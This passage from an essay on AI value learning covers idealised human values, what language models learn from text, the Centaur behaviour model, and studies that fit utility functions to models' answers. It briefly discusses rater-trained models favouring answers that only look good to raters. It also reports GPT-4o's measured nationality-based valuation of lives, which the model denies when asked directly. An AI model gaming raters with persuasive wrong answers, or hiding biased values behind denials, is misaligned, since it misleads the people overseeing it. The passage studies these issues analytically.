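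The designer must choose how far an idealised self may differ from the present person. Small changes would never let the AI reach options that people can't yet understand, while large ones might do so by creating a judge whose approval means little to anyone alive now. Yudkowsky's rule of listening to distant selves mainly when they object is a reasonable compromise, but it means forgoing some good things. Facts about human brains don't determine how much good people should give up to remain recognisable to themselves.

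### Asking people how to idealise them

The fisherman could remove some of the AI's difficulties by answering a question. If he says he wants to know what travel is like before he makes up his mind, the AI has a reason to put learning first. Such wishes are central to both the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" and Ku's procedure.

One alignment researcher described this approach as a theory of human error in which everything people do could be mistaken, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. Another objected that he could be mistaken about that too. He said he wanted freedom from manipulation only because he didn't know how to let an AI argue with him about his values safely, and that he might welcome it if he did. The first agreed that the theory was false as it stood, but thought it might still lead to a future close to the best one. This seems fair,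 since people have at least thought about the subject on which the theory treats them as most reliable.

People's answers also let them check an AI that claims to know them better than they know themselves. A software tester asked what he should conclude if an AI scanned his brain and told him he really wanted to kill his father. He would deny it, but his denial could mean either that the AI was faulty or that it was right about him. He thought AIs would need people's answers for at least the first ten thousand scans. The reply was that designers should trust the AI because of the theory behind it and test it only where people can check its claims. That would work for Fred's diamond, but nobody can check a claim about what he would value after a thousand years of reflection.

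Yudkowsky treats testimony differently for humans and for AIs. Among friends, if Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky considers the matter settled. His proposed AI would instead predict what people would say after many changes, and he would prefer that it not argue with them or show them its reasoning. This protects people from being talked into things. But the predicted answer depends on how the AI frames the hypothetical question, and the person never gets a chance to say that the AI misunderstood.

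Testimony therefore works best in small steps, with the real person answering after each one. The result can still depend on the order of the steps, because the fisherman might answer differently after reflecting than before. But he can choose the order himself, and most people would rather live with the results of their own choices than with the results of a programmer's.

But the AI also needs a reason to treat what people say as guidance on how to idealise them, because otherwise their statements are only more behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation, as the observer of the hurried homeopathy patient did. This would often help, but the lottery player may spend an hour choosing his numbers and five seconds answering a question about his life, in which case his choice of numbers would get more weight than his answer.

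The designers could tell the AI which answers to trust, such as those a particular person types at a particular keyboard in reply to a particular question. Specifying those answers would take few bits, as pointing at humanity would. The AI would still have to understand the words, so the designers could give it a very large amount of human writing.

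## What language models learn about human values from text

Developers make a language model by training a neural network to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. They don't give it a theory of what people want, so anything it learns about human values comes from the text. This makes language models a partial test of Nesov's early hope. They learn from human writing, whereas Nesov's AI would start from the facts of the world with nothing marked as writing.

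Text contains a lot that behaviour leaves out. A shop camera can record a man buying a lottery ticket every week. In a letter, he might write that he knows he'll never win but likes having something to think about on the bus, or that he wishes he had saved the money. Once the pipe arrives, the woman at the well can write that she misses the walk. People also write about each other's mistakes. When a novelist writes that a dieter meant to be good and ate the cake anyway, the novelist labels being good as her goal and eating the cake as a lapse, and Armstrong's complete brain scan lacked these labels.

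In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, text is still only behaviour, like answers to a survey. But letters, novels and advice columns contain millions of examples of people separating goals from errors, so a good predictor of text has to learn how people usually tell the two apart. It can learn many of the normative assumptions that nobody could list by hand.

This makes text a human-specific starting point in the form of data. A full physical description of the Earth would include every book as ink on paper, but would not mark the ink as more important than the grain of the paper. The developers select the writing and supply it already divided into characters. They need far less theory than Lewis's interpreter, who had to know which desires are reasonable, but they still choose which part of the physical record the machine learns from.

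### A model of human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model can predict what people do. They took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on plain-English transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They call the result Centaur. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They trained these only to predict the participants' responses, not the instructions around them.

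They trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They then tested it on experiments that differed from those in the training data. One replaced the spaceships of a familiar task with magic carpets, another offered three options where similar experiments had offered two, and a third tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data. The table scores each model by the average of −ln(p), as Knox and colleagues did for choices between clips, so lower is better. Scores can't be compared across rows because the experiments offered different numbers of options.

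| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

For new participants, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64 per cent for Centaur, 56 for Llama and 57 for the specialised models. Llama came close to the specialised models, which psychologists had designed for particular experiments, without any training on these records. This suggests that a model can learn a good deal about how people choose from ordinary text. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

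Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own output, so that each choice became part of the input for the next. In a task with two slot machines, it earned 54.1 points on average, close to the 52.8 that people earned. Its internal activity was a better predictor than Llama's of brain scans from people doing one of the tasks, though Centaur's training included no brain data.

Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the records come mostly from people in rich, educated, Western countries, contain little about individual differences such as age or personality, and exclude any experiment that can't be put into words.

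### Prediction without a division into goals and errors

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on a path towards a unified model of behaviour, not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms for how people think. The same method could be trained on any behaviour, including behaviour that humans did not produce. Binz and colleagues did show that Centaur itself is specific to people. When predicting another player's moves in simple economic games, it was right 64 per cent of the time about human players and 35 per cent about an artificial player with matching statistics. Human participants had shown the same pattern. But this doesn't answer the criticism, which is about what the method could fit.

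The criticism matters here because a method that can fit any behaviour can do so without modelling goals. In one of the experiments, participants choose between a certain 3 points and an 80 per cent chance of 4 points, which is worth 3.2 points on average. Someone who takes the certain 3 may have misjudged the gamble, or may understand it and dislike risk. If 60 per cent of people take the certain 3, Centaur should predict 0.6 and get the same score under either explanation. Shah and colleagues' network had the same limitation. It predicted simulated walkers best when it had learned almost nothing useful about their goals.

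Psychologists can often say which choices are errors, but they rely on information they supplied themselves. In the spaceship task, a participant picks one of two ships, lands on one of two planets and asks an alien for treasure. Each ship usually goes to a particular planet. Suppose a participant takes the first ship, which makes an unusual trip to the second ship's planet, and finds treasure there. A participant who considers where each ship usually goes will take the second ship next time, while one who just repeats whatever led to treasure will take the first ship again.

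*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which assesses Centaur against a theoretical framework, treats using the map as optimal and repeating as suboptimal. It defines the human "error profile" by how much each participant relies on each strategy, and finds that Centaur reproduces the spread of strategies among people. This is good evidence that Centaur has learned the pattern of behaviour. The pattern can count as one of errors because the experimenters told people to look for treasure. A participant who found the map tiresome and cared little about imaginary treasure might not be making an error by repeating. Many of the transcripts also state the goal, so Centaur is given what Nesov's AI would have to find.

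### What a language model can infer from choices

Binz and colleagues also asked a language model to infer from people's choices how they had decided. They gave DeepSeek-R1, which is designed to reason in words before answering, records of people choosing between two products. Four experts, with known reliabilities of 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent, had rated each product good or bad. DeepSeek-R1 produced several explanations, including that people choose the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

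The researchers turned this explanation into a formula and measured its fit with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. The formula scored 181.7, better than all three strategies considered in the original study. Centaur scored 72.5, so people's choices had predictable patterns that the formula missed. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. Replacing the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations lowered the score to 71.7.

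In this case, a language model suggested a hypothesis about human decision-making that improved on published ones. But people picked out the promising explanation from those it gave and corrected it. The inference also covered only the planner, since everyone involved already knew that the participants were trying to pick the better product.

If we know a person's goal, we can assess even a choice that looks strange. In one of the recorded cases, the 90 per cent expert favoured product A, the 80 and 70 per cent experts favoured product B, and the fourth liked both. The participant chose A. If the experts make their mistakes independently, the first expert's rating favours A by 9 to 1, and the other two together favour B by 4 × 7/3, or about 9.3 to 1, so A was only a slightly worse choice than B. If the participant wanted something else, such as to agree with the most respected expert, A might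 have been exactly right, but we can't tell from the choice alone which goal they had.

### Has the hard part become easy?

The most optimistic view of language models is that we can set such inferences aside and ask the model what is good. Matthew Barnett directed this argument at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worked, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). MIRI's researchers had long argued that human values are complicated and that it would be hard to write down a function that scores outcomes as people would. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and the genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it.

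Barnett distinguished understanding human values from providing a value function that others can use. A machine that understands what people want might still lie about it or stay silent. But GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. Barnett inferred that developers would soon be able to describe an outcome to a similar model, ask how good it is, and use the answer as a value function about as accurate as an ordinary person's judgement. He concluded that specifying human values had turned out to be easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

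This is a strong argument against the view that somebody would have to program values in piece by piece. A language model would be unlikely to endorse the genie's mistake. But the function takes its input in words, whereas an older description of the ideal, which Barnett quotes, is a function that receives "a complete but purely physical description of the universe" and returns what people truly value. To use a language model in that role, something must first turn the particles in the shop into a sentence such as "a man buys a lottery ticket". Writing that sentence requires picking out the agent and deciding which facts about him are worth mentioning. Models that accept pictures need less of this help, and Barnett expected them to extend the argument beyond text.

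Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a very intelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting something into the machine's preferences, and that the complexity of human values made this harder because there was more to get in. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful but wouldn't bring the machine much closer to working. Barnett answered that he had explicitly granted that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. His point was about a third thing, a function that people can consult.

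In the same discussion, someone summarised Barnett's position as saying that a very short program can now point to human values by calling GPT and asking it what's good. A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. A defender replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge of the situation. That makes the model a better adviser than the stranger, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to act on the advice.

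Soares raised an objection closer to Nesov's question. He thought the hard part had always been singling out things that would still be good if a powerful AI pursued them as far as it could, not working out that you should call for help when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. In his view, people can't single out such things directly either, although sufficiently careful people might do it indirectly, such as through long reflection. An AI could instead consult the language model's picture of human reflection, but Soares expected small flaws in that picture to compound into large differences in the conclusions reached.

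Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "human values". Barnett means the judgements that ordinary people would give now, and he reads coherent extrapolated volition as an ideal to hope for rather than a minimum for safety. The evidence favours him on that meaning, but Nesov asked about the idealised function. A language model trained on many memoirs by people who left home or stayed can write a plausible account of what the young man in the fishing village would want after years of thought. But it could write equally plausible accounts for the version of him who learned first and the version who reflected first. Text may record many ways a person's values can develop without containing a shared view of which should count.

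### Selecting one of the concepts

A model trained on text has to predict the writing of both kind people and swindlers. It therefore learns many concepts close to "what is good for this person", including what the person says they want, what their spouse wants for them and what a stranger would rate highly. Some further process has to select one of these concepts as the target.

Better knowledge doesn't by itself make a simplicity prior favour the right target. One researcher pointed out that a more capable model makes every target easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose a crude model needs a further 1,000 bits to pick out "what people want" and 990 to pick out "what people rate highly". A better model, which already has both concepts, might need only 30 and 20. The right target is now far easier to describe, but the wrong one is still ten bits shorter, so a simplicity prior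 still favours it by about a thousand to one.

Developers mostly select the target with human ratings, written principles or prompts. Ratings are the same kind of comparisons that led Marklund and colleagues' learner to confuse means with ends. Even without that confusion, "good for people" and "looks good to the people giving ratings" fit nearly all the same data. They differ when an answer is persuasive but wrong, which is when raters are least able to notice.

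Written principles can be short because the model has already learned the language. "Help him as a good friend would" is one line, but a model trained on text about friendship can infer much of what it means. The line still leaves a lot open, since some friends would buy the man a ticket for his birthday and others would hide his wallet. Developers have to choose the principles, train the model to act on them, and check the results.

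Changing the prompt can make the same model express different values for the length of a conversation. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had one version of Llama answer as each of more than 30 American politicians and party averages, and compared the resulting opinions on 150 policy proposals. The model had learned something about all these outlooks from text, and the prompt determined which one it expressed.

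Mazeika and colleagues also tried to give a smaller model a set of values. They took profiles of citizens from United States census data, had a language model simulate an assembly of these people, and trained the smaller model to match the assembly's preferences. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions held back for testing. No actual citizens took part, and the researchers call the experiment a proof of concept. It suggests that training a model towards a set of values is fairly easy once somebody has chosen them, but here the researchers themselves decided to use an assembly and to base it on Americans.

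### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

*Utility Engineering* mainly investigates whether language models have preferences of their own. It is a useful comparison for Nesov's question because an observer can ask a model any question as often as needed, which nobody can do with a person.

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models pairs of these and required each model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, half of them with the order reversed. Then they gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and chose the numbers that best matched the answers under the rule

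P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the fall in poverty has an average of 1, the kayak has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the fall in poverty 84 per cent of the time.

This procedure works only on a system with stable preferences. When the researchers fitted utilities to random answers, the utilities predicted 50.3 per cent of new comparisons correctly, no better than chance. Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers predicted 92.0 per cent correctly. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples tested, and GPT-4o's ranking stayed much the same across seven languages. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the larger models' internal activity.

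A utility function can summarise a complex system's choices well without any assumption about what the system should want. That is a success for the simple version of Nesov's idea, though it depended on researchers choosing the outcomes and describing them in words. The forced choice also loses information, because someone who finds freedom and security impossible to compare still has to answer "A" or "B", and fitting a utility function then puts both on one scale.

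The measured utilities also combine a model's beliefs with its desires. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that believes cancer has already been cured may give a low utility to the news that it has been. An observer unaware of this belief would conclude that the model cares little about cancer.

The numbers also don't separate goals from errors. From GPT-4o's choices, the researchers calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's. The researchers treat the trade as the hidden value, but everything the model says also fits the view that the denial is the value and the trade is a bias in how it answers odd questions about numbers of lives.

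The treatment of delay is another example. Larger models' choices between 1,000 dollars now and more money later followed the hyperbolic curve that describes human impatience. Mazeika and colleagues included this pattern in their account of the models' values. Evans and colleagues studied the same curve in the example of Alice walking past the doughnut shop, but they treated it as the source of her mistake and left it out of what she really wanted.

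The study comes closest to testing the difference between ends and means with a set of 20 short scenarios. In one, Bob has a 70 per cent chance of promotion and a 30 per cent chance of burning out and leaving if he works hard. If he doesn't, the chances are 20 and 80 per cent. Suppose a model values his promotion at 10 and his burning out at 0. If it cares about hard work only for its results, it should value his working hard at 7 and his not doing so at 2. The researchers measured how far each model's utilities departed from this pattern, and found that more capable models generally departed less.

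The researchers conclude that these models value some things as means to others. But a model that valued hard work at 7 and promotion at 10, each for its own sake, would give the same answers. When the researchers put unrealistic probabilities into the calculation, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the fit was much worse, which they take as further evidence. But one would expect the same result from a model that had learned a fixed liking for hard work from people who live where it usually leads to promotion.

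The test also assumes that any reward comes at the end of the story. This story ends with a promotion, which most people would want for the salary or for somebody's respect. If the researchers wrote a longer story in which Bob spends the salary, the fitted reward would move to whatever they put last.
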